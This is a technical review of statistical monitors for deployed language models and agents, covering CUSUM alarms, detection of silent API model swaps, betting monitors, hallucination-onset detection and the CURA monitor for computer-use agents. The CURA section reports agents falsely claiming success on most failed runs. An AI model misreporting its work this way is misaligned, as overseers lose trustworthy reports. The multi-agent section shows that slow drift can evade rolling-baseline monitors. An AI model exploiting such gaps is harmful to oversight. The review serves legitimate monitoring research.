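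To compare how quickly monitors detect gradual failures, evaluators first need to agree on a rule for when such a failure begins. A lasting rise in the error rate across runs fits the theory best, because it continues until someone intervenes and later runs keep adding evidence of it.

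## When a deployed system's error rate rises

A lasting rise in an agent's error rate can begin when the model is updated, when a tool starts returning data in a new format, or when new users bring harder requests.

In June 2026 Yao Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech, argued that operators should watch deployed language models for such changes with sequential alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* replaces the question of whether an answer is good with the question of whether the system's behaviour has changed. Each completed interaction t consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback from a user or tool. The operator reduces it to a monitored score Zₜ, which could record whether a person corrected the answer or how well it agrees with the retrieved documents. A detection statistic Wₜ combines the scores so far. The alarm time is

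τ = inf{ t ≥ 1 : Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b },

the first interaction at which the statistic exceeds the threshold b. The operator chooses b to limit false alarms while the system behaves as it did in a reference period. CUSUM is one possible Wₜ.

After an alarm, the operator might switch to a fallback, call in a reviewer or suspend a feature. They may also need to rebuild any error bounds calibrated on the old behaviour. Xie's article, a short discussion piece without experiments, leaves the choice of score to the operator, although that choice matters a great deal in practice.

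### From 2% errors to 10%

Suppose an update raises an agent's failure rate from 2% to 10% of runs, and a checker labels every finished run correctly. CUSUM adds log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 to its running total for a failed run and log(0.90/0.98) = −0.085 for a good one, so one failure outweighs 18 good runs. Before the update, the increments average −0.051 and the total keeps returning to zero. Afterwards, they average +0.084, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats per checked run.

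If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 runs, the short formula from the theory gives a delay of log(1,000)/0.084, or about 82 runs. The formula again overstates the delay when false alarms are allowed this often. A CUSUM with a threshold of about 3.5 nats meets this limit and detects the rise in about 38 runs on average. Starting from zero, it raises an alarm after three failures with no more than 15 successful runs between them.

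| Failure rate after the change | Runs checked | Delay by short formula | Failures meanwhile | Delay of tuned CUSUM | Failures meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 82 runs | 8 | 38 runs | 4 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 546 runs | 55 | 216 runs | 22 |
| 4% | All | 870 runs | 35 | 170 runs | 7 |

Checking a tenth of the runs lengthens the delay less than tenfold, because fewer checks also give fewer chances of a false alarm. The budget now allows one false alarm per 100 checks. A threshold of 1.61 nats or less would raise an alarm at every failure. Even a healthy system fails once per 50 checks, so this would exceed the budget. With a threshold just above 1.61 nats, CUSUM needs two failures within 20 checks to raise an alarm. Once the error rate has risen, this takes about 22 checks, or 216 runs. During that time 22 runs fail, and the checker sees only about two.

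When the operator checks every run, the rise to 4% takes more than four times as long to detect as the rise to 10%. But the smaller rise adds fewer failures per run, and in both cases about three more runs fail before the CUSUM alarm than would have failed without the rise.

A less accurate checker also adds delay. Suppose it flags 80% of failed runs and 5% of good ones. When the failure rate rises from 2% to 10%, the share of flagged runs rises from 6.5% to 12.5%. Each run then provides an average of only 0.024 nats of evidence that the rate has changed, and the delay from the short formula grows from 82 runs to 291.

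Guessing the wrong size for the change adds less delay here. A CUSUM tuned for a rise to 10% detects a rise to 4% after about 200 runs, compared with 170 for one tuned for 4%. It is much harder to allow for a change that the monitored score does not reflect at all.

### Silent changes behind an interface

Many companies access a language model only through a provider's interface, and the provider may replace or modify the model without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for customers to detect such changes. It uses test prompts instead of live traffic, chosen so that even a tiny change to the model shows up in a few replies.

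At temperature zero, a model picks its top-ranked token, so most prompts give the same first token before and after a small change to the model. On some prompts, two tokens are nearly tied for first place, and repeated queries return sometimes one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the model's weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token each time. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs and prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change generally grows without limit on border inputs and shrinks to zero on all others. To find border inputs, they send very short random prompts three times each and keep the ones that get different replies.

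In tests on open models that the researchers had modified themselves, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only output tokens reached 0.61 at the same cost. The first method detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87.

The researchers then followed 53 commercial endpoints (each one model served by one provider) for 23 days. Once a day they sampled each border input three times and measured how far the replies had moved from the reference distribution, using total variation distance. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no replies in common. A model that used to split evenly between two tokens and now always gives one of them scores 0.5. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days.

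Eight of the 53 endpoints changed in this sense. One of these changes matches a public changelog, which records that on 29 January 2026 the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. At this rate, a typical endpoint would have a lasting change every three to five months.

The four-day rule suits a count made afterwards. A live alarm based on it would take at least four days to go off, even though the evidence from a border input can be clear on the first day. The method also detects changes of any kind, including improvements, so an operator who gets an alarm still has to find out whether more runs are failing.

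### Betting on what has changed

For text, operators rarely have a usable model of normal behaviour, let alone of the change to come. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, replace the likelihood ratio with a bet that can change at every observation. Before observation Xₜ arrives, the monitor uses the earlier data to choose a function fₜ that should be higher on changed data than on normal data. An example is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a document comes from after the change. The return on the bet, rₜ, is fₜ(Xₜ) minus the average of fₜ over a calibration set of documents from before any change. The monitor's accumulated wealth is

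Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ), with M₀ = 0,

and it alarms when Mₜ reaches 1/α. The stake λ is 0.5 in all the experiments.

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion with 1 + λrₜ in place of the likelihood ratio. If nothing has changed and the calibration average is exact, returns average zero no matter how the monitor chooses fₜ. The usual false-alarm bound then applies, so the average run length is at least 1/α. With a finite calibration set, this guarantee is approximate. Zhou and colleagues prove that it holds in the limit as the set grows, and 30 documents were enough in their simulations.

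Suppose fₜ is 1 if a note contains irrelevant introductory text and 0 otherwise, with a calibration average of 0.3. With a cautious stake of 0.5, a note with such text multiplies the wealth by 1.35 and a note without it multiplies the wealth by 0.85. If the share of notes with irrelevant text rises to 0.6, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of about 0.115 per note. This is about 40% less than the 0.192 per note from a likelihood ratio that uses both shares. A stake of 1.43 would match the likelihood ratio, but choosing it requires knowing the new share in advance.

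The researchers tried the method on an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated the scribe's model on 25 February 2026 without disclosing what it changed. Each observation was the set of edits a clinician made to one draft in the 60 days before or after the update. Monitors that kept revising their bets detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure of change.

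One version had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the edits and drafts, then bet on the questions whose answers had shifted. In one simulated stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical content fell from 93% to 60%, and rheumatologists reported that the notes had improved. An alarm in this case correctly identifies a change, but an operator looking for errors would count it as false. The answers may also shift when the notes have not, if the provider of the question-answering model silently replaces it, as happened to the Mistral endpoint.

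A monitor can also bet on errors directly. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) considers a question-answering service that returns a set of candidate answers. A miss occurs when the set omits the right answer. Fresh labelled questions give an upper bound b on the miss rate, and the monitor bets that the miss rate exceeds b. Its wealth starts at 1, and each query multiplies it by 1 + λ(m − b), where m is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The false-alarm budget limits the probability of any false alarm during the whole deployment, which is stricter than a limit on the average run length.

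They compared the betting monitor with a CUSUM monitor that was given the true new miss rate. With an allowance of 10%, both detected rises to 14.6% or more within 5,000 queries in roughly 98% of simulations. Knowing the new rate helped most when the rise was small. CUSUM detected a rise to 12.3% in at least 92% of simulations, compared with 60% to 76% for the betting monitor, depending on its betting rule.

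When the system's scores shifted but every miss stayed the same, the betting monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of simulations, while a detector of any change in the scores did so in up to 97%. Dubey and Huo also found that the monitor should keep its wealth when the operator updates the system. With an update every 100 queries and a miss rate four points above the allowance, a monitor that kept its wealth detected the problem in 99.9% of simulations. Monitors that restarted at each update, with the same overall budget, detected it in at most 4.5%. However, the monitor can bet only on queries with a known right answer, and many deployed agents work on tasks where nobody has one.

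### When normal behaviour moves

Agents with a memory change as they learn, so their normal behaviour is hard to define. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that question one another and store the replies. The answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. The researchers reduced the group's state at each step to a single number and applied a Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when the number is more than k standard deviations from its average over a baseline period.

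With a fixed baseline taken from steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents kept learning, whereas with a rolling baseline of the latest 200 steps, the number stayed largely within the limits. But a rolling baseline also comes to include harmful changes. Helm and colleagues prove that when observations are independent before and after a sudden lasting shift, the shift can raise the chance of an alarm only during the first w steps after it, where w is the length of the baseline. After that, the baseline contains only observations from after the shift, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate.

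This can distort the average delay. If the baseline covers 200 steps and the first alarm comes 500 steps after the shift, the alarm is a coincidence, but the average would count it as a slow detection. CUSUM has the same weakness if it estimates its baseline from recent data. In the earlier example, a monitor that estimated the normal failure rate from its last 200 checks would treat 10% as normal by the 200th check after the update.

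A gradual change may never trigger an alarm. In another simulation, one agent began giving a canned reply at step 400, eventually to 75% of questions. When this share rose over 10 steps, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it rose over 800 steps, the limits moved with the group and the number stayed mostly inside them. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly and did not recover. Helm and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how bad replies spread, that enough such agents acting slowly enough can shift the group by any amount up to a ceiling with almost no increase in alarms. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every slow attack.

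Using questions with known answers partly solves this problem. Dubey and Huo's allowance changes only when the operator supplies new labelled questions, so a slow rise in errors cannot raise it unnoticed. This does not help with harmful behaviour that leaves the system's answers to those questions correct.

### Two declines at Anthropic

Companies seldom publish enough dates to reconstruct a real detection delay. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done so twice. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing fault began on 5 August 2025, at first sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Some users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change in load balancing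 sent more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints rose sharply. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed the routing fix on 4 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the bugs on 9 September and reported on 12 September that engineers had identified the root causes. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September.

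The second decline affected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three product changes in March and April 2026. The first change lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. The third change was an instruction to write shorter messages.

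| Change | Onset | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output, such as stray Thai characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug in token selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
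| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The two longest cases took about a month each, for different reasons. In 2025, about three weeks passed before the reports led to an investigation, and the routing fix followed within days. In 2026, Anthropic began investigating in early March, within days of the first change, but took until April to reverse it. Anthropic had made that change deliberately, knew its date, and had measured slightly lower intelligence in its own tests, so no change detector could have shortened those 34 days. The company had to learn that users preferred better answers to faster ones. By late April, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026).

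In both years users noticed the decline before the company's evaluations detected it. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, which can leave a test score unchanged. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred. In 2026, several weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the instruction to write shorter messages. In a broader set of tests run later, scores on one test fell by 3%.

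Averaging over all traffic also hid the routing fault. Anthropic published no failure rates, but the rates from the earlier example illustrate the effect. If 2% of normal requests fail and 10% of misrouted ones do, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate only from 2% to 2.06%. With one false alarm per ten million checked requests, a CUSUM would need more than 350,000 checked requests to detect this rise. Misrouting 16% of requests raises the rate to 3.3%, which the CUSUM would detect in fewer than 3,000. A separate CUSUM for each group of servers would detect the fault much sooner. If a group received only misrouted requests, its failure rate would be 10%, and its CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 150 checked requests in that group, or fewer than 20,000 across the whole service, with the same overall rate of false alarms.

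## Catching the start of a hallucination in streamed text

Anthropic's declines lasted days or weeks, but a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement in a model's output) may last only a few words. Chat services usually display each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it, so the reader may see a hallucination before any monitor reacts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats hallucination detection as a change-detection problem and measures the number of tokens between the first hallucinated token and the alarm.

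The data come from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses by six language models. Each model had to answer a question, summarise a news story or describe a business using only the source text it was given. Annotators marked every stretch of words that contradicted the source or had no support in it. Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 of these responses, 943 of which contain at least one hallucination. The responses average about 126 tokens, and each token here is a whole word.

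### A two-state model and a floor of 1.3 tokens

In Itkin's model, every token is either faithful or hallucinated, and its state depends only on the state of the token before it. A faithful token has a 0.4% chance of being followed by a hallucinated one. A hallucinated token has a 90.7% chance of being followed by another, so the mean length of a hallucination is 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens. Making the state depend on two, three or four earlier tokens hardly helped, as each extra token improved the log-likelihood by only about 0.3%.

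A monitor cannot observe these states directly, so Itkin's detectors use 33 numbers per token, such as whether the word occurs in the source, how improbable it is under a small language model, and another model's score for how strongly the sentence contradicts the source. Itkin estimates that these features provide 3.5 nats of evidence per hallucinated token. If one false alarm is allowed per 100 faithful tokens, the lower bound on delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

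### Five detectors at the same false-alarm rate

The first detector is a CUSUM that assumes each feature follows a bell curve. Two others score each token separately and raise an alarm when a single score is high enough. One is a linear classifier, and the other uses decision trees to combine features in nonlinear ways. The last two use a recurrent network, which processes the tokens in order and keeps a summary of the earlier ones. One raises an alarm when the network's score is high enough, and the other adds the scores up in a CUSUM. Itkin set each threshold to allow one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

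| Detector | Average delay for caught onsets (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve CUSUM | about 41 | – |
| Linear classifier | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, single scores | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network with CUSUM detects a hallucination 19 tokens sooner than the linear classifier. About two-thirds of this gain comes from scoring single tokens better, since the nonlinear classifier is already 13 tokens faster without CUSUM. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier saves another 4.5 tokens. Replacing that classifier with the recurrent network saves 1.9 more, which is within the noise. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, CUSUM saved 3.4 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

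### Counting the missed onsets

These delays cover only the onsets that each detector caught. Itkin also computed an average that counts each missed onset as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response, as *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does with reasoning steps. This average ranges from 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin concludes that the detectors catch under a third of onsets, which is true of every detector with a reported figure except the nonlinear classifier.

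One variant that Itkin tried caught only 2% of onsets and had an average delay of 80.6 tokens. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore average a little over 80 tokens, only 15 to 25 more than the main detectors.

An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss. Such alarms are common at this setting because one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one per clean response of average length.

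At least part of the low recall results from a false-alarm budget that is too loose, although Itkin attributes it to a tight one. Tightening the budget from one false alarm per 50 tokens to one per 200 raised the share of onsets caught by the recurrent network with CUSUM from 19% to 32%. A tighter budget requires a higher threshold, which can only delay a detector's first alarm. The extra catches must therefore come from responses in which the lower threshold had set off an alarm before the hallucination began.

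A useful baseline for these results is a monitor that ignores the text and raises an alarm at random on 1% of tokens. If the onset comes after 50 faithful tokens and 80 tokens remain, which is roughly typical of this data, the random monitor has a 60% chance of reaching the onset without an alarm, and then a 55% chance of raising one before the end. It catches 33% of onsets with an average delay of 34 tokens, or about 65 tokens with misses counted. The linear classifier does hardly better. The recurrent network with CUSUM reacts much faster than chance when it catches an onset, so it does detect a real signal, but it catches fewer onsets than random alarms would.

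Counting misses may also change which detector looks best. If every miss counts as a delay of 81 tokens, the nonlinear classifier averages about 56 tokens and the recurrent network with CUSUM about 64. But the difference may not be robust. In a separate experiment, Itkin retrained the recurrent network and kept the versions with the lowest average delay when misses were included. These caught 34% of onsets and averaged 55 tokens.

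### The information-rate theorem

Even when it catches the start of a hallucination, the fastest detector takes about nine times as long as the lower bound of 1.3 tokens. Itkin's theorem describes how much delay an imperfect score adds.

Let Y be the amount that a token adds to the CUSUM total. On average, Y is negative for faithful tokens and positive for hallucinated ones, but it need not be the true log-likelihood ratio. Let E₀ denote an average over faithful tokens and E₁ an average over hallucinated ones, and let ω be the positive number for which E₀[exp(ωY)] = 1. With a high threshold h, the average run length to false alarm is roughly exp(ωh), and the delay is roughly h/E₁[Y]. Combining the two gives

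delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I, where I = ω·E₁[Y].

I is the score's information rate, the evidence per token that the detector uses. By the theorem, I cannot exceed the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, and the two are equal only if ωY is the log-likelihood ratio.

Itkin derives the theorem from a general result called the Donsker-Varadhan formula. It also follows from the fact that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. If L is the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀, then

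I − D = E₁[log(exp(ωY)/L)] ≤ log E₁[exp(ωY)/L] = log E₀[exp(ωY)] = 0.

The second-to-last step works because dividing by L turns an average over hallucinated tokens into an average over faithful ones.

Making a detector uniformly more or less confident therefore does not help. Doubling every Y doubles E₁[Y] but halves ω, so I stays the same. Itkin also tried reshaping the scores to match the labels more closely, but this raised I by only 12%.

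For the recurrent network with CUSUM, ω is 0.95 and E₁[Y] is 0.82, so I is 0.78 nats per token, 4.5 times less than the estimated 3.5 nats in the features. This rate predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the actual delay. The formula assumes independent scores, but the network's scores for neighbouring faithful tokens have a correlation of 0.94, so each token adds little new evidence. The standard correction for this correlation predicts 126 tokens, which is far too many.

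A more basic problem with this comparison is that the formula gives a minimum delay averaged over all onsets, while the measured 11.5 tokens covers only the 24% that the detector caught. With misses counted, the detectors' delays are more than 40 times that minimum. The theorem also applies to scores based on one token at a time, whereas the recurrent network uses all the earlier text. The factor of 4.5 is therefore a rough indication of how much evidence the detector fails to use.

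### How firm the floor is

The floor depends on the estimate of 3.5 nats, which assumes that the 33 features are independent and follow bell curves. Neither assumption is realistic, since some features are yes-or-no values and others are running averages over overlapping stretches of text. The CUSUM built on the same assumptions was the slowest of the five detectors. Itkin attributes its failure to the bell-curve assumption, so there is little apparent reason to trust that assumption for the floor.

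Itkin also measured how far the features' averages shift at a hallucination, allowing for correlations between features. That shift alone provides only 0.40 nats, which would put the floor at 11.5 tokens. This happens to equal the delay of the recurrent network with CUSUM. The calculation ignores all other differences, so it isn't a better estimate, but it shows how much the floor depends on the method. Itkin advises treating the 1.3-token floor as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and considers it optimistic because neighbouring tokens share evidence.

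If missing evidence were the main problem, better features should shorten the delay. Itkin tested this on responses from one model, Llama-2-7B-chat, by having it write five more answers to each prompt and checking each sentence of the response against them. By one estimate, this new feature added 0.83 nats of evidence. But retraining the detector with it barely changed the delay, which was 51.3 tokens before and 52.6 after, counting misses. Either the estimate is wrong or the detector cannot use the added evidence.

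Some of the features are also unavailable in a live stream. The detectors take them from Itkin's earlier system, described in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026). One feature is the token's position as a share of the whole response, which is unknown until the response ends. The contradiction scores apply to whole sentences, so the score for a sentence's first word already depends on its last. A live monitor would have to wait for the end of each sentence or score fragments, and its delays would probably be longer than those measured.

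The floor applies only to these features and this false-alarm budget. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports a monitor that reads a model's internal activations and reacts an average of 1.2 tokens after onset, with 68.4% recall for wrong names and similar items. The paper reports 71.8% precision rather than a false-alarm rate per token, so the monitor's speed is not directly comparable with Itkin's results.

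### Hallucinations that end before the alarm

*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) explains that the usual delay criteria assume a change lasts much longer than the average detection delay. Itkin argues that 11 tokens is long enough, but the fastest detector also takes 11 tokens to react. Under the two-state model, only about a third of hallucinations last more than 11 tokens. Real hallucinations are often shorter than the model implies, and Itkin's earlier paper found a median length of 5 tokens across the whole collection.

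A detector can get credit for an alarm that comes after the hallucination has ended. Such an alarm may be a delayed reaction, a response to a second hallucination or a false alarm. Second hallucinations are common. Niu and colleagues counted 14,289 hallucinated spans in 7,664 responses.

Average delay is still a reasonable measure if the service can retract or correct a sentence the user has already seen. If the aim is to keep false words off the screen, the share of hallucinations caught within a few tokens of their start is more informative. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues this for short changes in general. For one version of this measure, *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* proves that the optimal rule uses only the most recent observations, as many as fit in the permitted delay.

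### Where a hallucination begins

A delay of one or two tokens means little if annotators cannot agree to within a few words on where a hallucination starts. Two annotators independently labelled each RAGTruth response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% on the exact spans.

One example from the collection shows the difficulty. The source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model advised scheduling the appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked all eleven words as a hallucination, but the advice agrees with the source until "best pictures". A monitor that reacted at "best" would be as fast as could reasonably be expected, yet its measured delay would still be 9 tokens.

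The labels also count unsupported statements as hallucinations even when they may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. This makes sense for a service that must stick to its sources, but not for one that only needs to catch falsehoods.

Many hallucinations may have no label. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a second annotation of 408 test examples increased the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. If the new labels are right, some of Itkin's false alarms were correct, and some alarms that seemed too early came after a hallucination had started. Other delays would be longer than reported because the first error came before the first label. Rescoring the same detectors with the new labels would show which effect is larger.

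### What AUROC left out

Itkin's earlier paper ranked detectors by AUROC over all tokens. The linear classifier scored 0.730, a forward recurrent network 0.802, and a network that reads the text in both directions 0.840. The highest-scoring detector needs words the model has not yet written, so it cannot monitor a live stream.

AUROC also gives the onset no special weight. Most hallucinated tokens come later in a span, so a detector can improve its score by recognising the middle and end of hallucinations while missing their beginnings. In a separate test, the linear classifier detected 52% of onsets within three tokens, despite its lower AUROC, while the two-way network detected 30%. However, the linear classifier's alarms were less precise (10% against 17%), so the test did not compare the two at equal false-alarm rates.

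An overall AUROC can also hide a signal that is strong at the start of a hallucination and weak afterward. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examined how uncertain four of the RAGTruth models were about each token they produced. Uncertainty separated the first token of a hallucination from faithful tokens with an AUROC near 0.8, but later tokens with one barely above 0.5. Once a model has written a wrong name, it has little uncertainty about the words that follow from it. A CUSUM using this signal would therefore accumulate little evidence after the first token, and a monitor that missed the onset would gain little by waiting.

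A monitor can flag more of the right tokens without raising the alarm any earlier. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm only after several flagged tokens in a row. This rule suppresses isolated false flags, so the threshold for flagging a token can be lower within the same false-alarm budget. With the lower threshold, the monitors flagged more of the tokens in the warning period before a failure, but their first alarm came no earlier.

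## Alarms for computer-use agents with a limit on false alarms

A computer-use agent operates a desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor for such an agent and sets its threshold so that the monitor interrupts no more than a chosen share of successful runs. This limits false alarms per run, whereas Itkin's limit was per token.

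The agent was run on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in office programs, a browser, an image editor and other software. One language model, qwen3.7-plus, filled three roles: a gate that checks whether the task is feasible, a planner, and an executor that carries out the plan in up to 100 steps. The agent fully solved 290 tasks.

Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, an even higher share than Advani found elsewhere. Six ran out of steps, and a provider's content filter stopped one. The executor had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls, partly because its instructions reserve the tool for unrecoverable errors and tell it not to second-guess the gate. In four of the seven impossible tasks that the gate wrongly let through, the executor wrote in its reasoning that the task was infeasible, then deferred to the gate.

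The agent's behaviour often gave more warning than its final report. In one failed run, the executor wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that it was done. A long run was also a warning sign, since claims of success were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps but only 41% of the time after more than fifty.

### Six signals in one CUSUM

CURA computes six numbers after each step, without calling a language model:

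| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Change of approach | Share of the last ten steps with phrases such as "not working" or "try again" in the reasoning |
| Output tokens | How much text the agent produces |
| Unusual step | How far the step's duration, screen change, tokens and reasoning length are from those of similar actions in successful runs |
| Surprise | How much the new screen differs from a prediction learned from successful runs |
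| Spread of visits | How evenly the agent's time is spread over different screens (their entropy) |
| Novelty | How much recent screens differ from earlier ones; low novelty counts as a risk |

The monitor puts all six on a common scale by subtracting a reference mean and dividing by a standard deviation. It reverses the sign of novelty and adds the results to get a score Sₜ. A CUSUM then accumulates the scores:

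Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5), with W₀ = 0.

Subtracting 0.5 from each score makes the total tend to fall when behaviour is normal. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the alarm threshold is about 17. A run whose scores average 2 adds 1.5 per step and reaches the threshold in 12 steps.

Sₜ is not a log-likelihood ratio, and the signals overlap, since a long piece of reasoning raises both the token count and the measure of unusual steps. CUSUM is therefore not guaranteed to be optimal here, the formula |log α|/D does not apply, and the threshold has to be set from data.

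### Choosing the threshold on successful runs

The method for choosing the alarm threshold comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). It starts with a threshold so high that alarms are very rare, then lowers it in small steps. At each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true false-alarm rate is above the budget. It stops at the first threshold where it cannot reject this hypothesis and uses the previous one.

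Suppose the false-alarm limit is 10% and the operator has 100 successful runs for calibration. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, the chance of four or fewer alarms would be 2.4%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 5.8%. At 95% confidence, a threshold therefore passes the test only if it gives four or fewer alarms.

Testing many thresholds usually raises the risk that a bad one passes by luck. This method tests them in an order that does not depend on the data and stops at the first failure, so it can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes. The probability of that is at most 5%.

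The method needs no failed runs, but a low limit on false alarms requires many successful ones. Even if no successful run triggers an alarm, certifying a 10% limit takes 29 of them, a 5% limit takes 59 and a 1% limit takes 299. Kumar and colleagues had 290 successful runs, so they could not have certified a 1% limit with this test.

To check the guarantee, they split the successful runs 200 times into one part for fitting the signals, one for choosing the threshold and one for testing. The false-alarm rate on the test runs exceeded a 5% budget in 2.0% of splits, a 10% budget in 4.5% and a 20% budget in 6.5%. These shares of splits are close to the 5% that the method allows.

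The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor catches or how soon, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The limit applies to the average over all successful runs. With the limit set at 10%, the alarm went off in 10.8% of successful runs that used several applications and in none that used the image editor. An operator whose users mostly run tasks across several applications could therefore exceed the limit.

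The guarantee also no longer holds when the agent changes. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the planner with a stronger model and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. An operator would need to recalibrate the threshold after every such update, including updates the provider makes without notice.

### Recall at the same budget

Once a run has ended, CURA is hardly better than counting tokens. A classifier that combines eight signals from the whole run has an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for the total number of output tokens. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.101).

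The researchers then compared alarms that have to go off during the run. The two alternatives were a CUSUM on output tokens alone and a timer that raises an alarm at a fixed step. They chose all the thresholds with Learn-then-Test.

| False-alarm budget | Recall of CURA | Recall of token CUSUM | Recall of timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

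The token total partly measures how long the run lasted, which isn't known until the run ends. This helps explain why it works so well after the run ends and less well as a live alarm.

The comparison slightly favours the two simple alarms at the larger budgets, because their figures come from the same runs that set their thresholds, while CURA's come from held-out splits. CURA also gave fewer false alarms at each budget. However, the timer uses no information about what the agent does, but it still catches 47% of failures by going off at step 26. At the 10% and 20% budgets, CURA catches only about five to seven more of the 71 failures than the better simple alarm, which could be chance. At 20%, it catches about 13 more than the token CUSUM, a difference less likely to be chance.

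Most of the failures CURA catches are long, unproductive runs. At the 10% budget, it detected 17 of 28 failures on multi-application tasks, but only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in the word processor and media player. In the runs it missed, the agent typically finished quickly, repeated itself little, and confidently claimed success.

### Lead time without a known onset

At the 10% budget, CURA's alarms came a median of 31 steps before the end of the run. This is the lead time; the detection delay is unknown because nobody labelled when the errors began. Suppose the alarm goes off at step 49 of an 80-step run, a lead of 31 steps. The delay is 44 steps if the error began at step 5, but only 4 if it began at step 45. If the error began at step 60, the alarm came 11 steps before it.

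Lead time also depends on how long failed runs last. In these tests, they averaged 36 steps, 2.4 times as long as successful runs. If an agent loops until it reaches the 100-step cap, an alarm at step 49 has a lead of 51 steps. With a cap of 60, the same alarm would have a lead of 11 steps, even though the monitor reacted just as quickly.

A stricter budget even appears to give earlier warnings:

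| False-alarm budget | Threshold | Recall | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.7 | 0.28 | 42 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 0.42 | 31 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 0.61 | 19 |

These recall figures are slightly higher than those above because they come from the runs that set the thresholds. Raising the threshold can only delay the alarm in any one run. The median lead among caught failures grows because the monitor no longer catches failures in runs with little time left but still catches those in long runs. If each missed failure counts as a lead of zero, the median lead over all 71 failures is zero at both the 5% and 10% false-alarm limits, since the monitor misses more than half of them.

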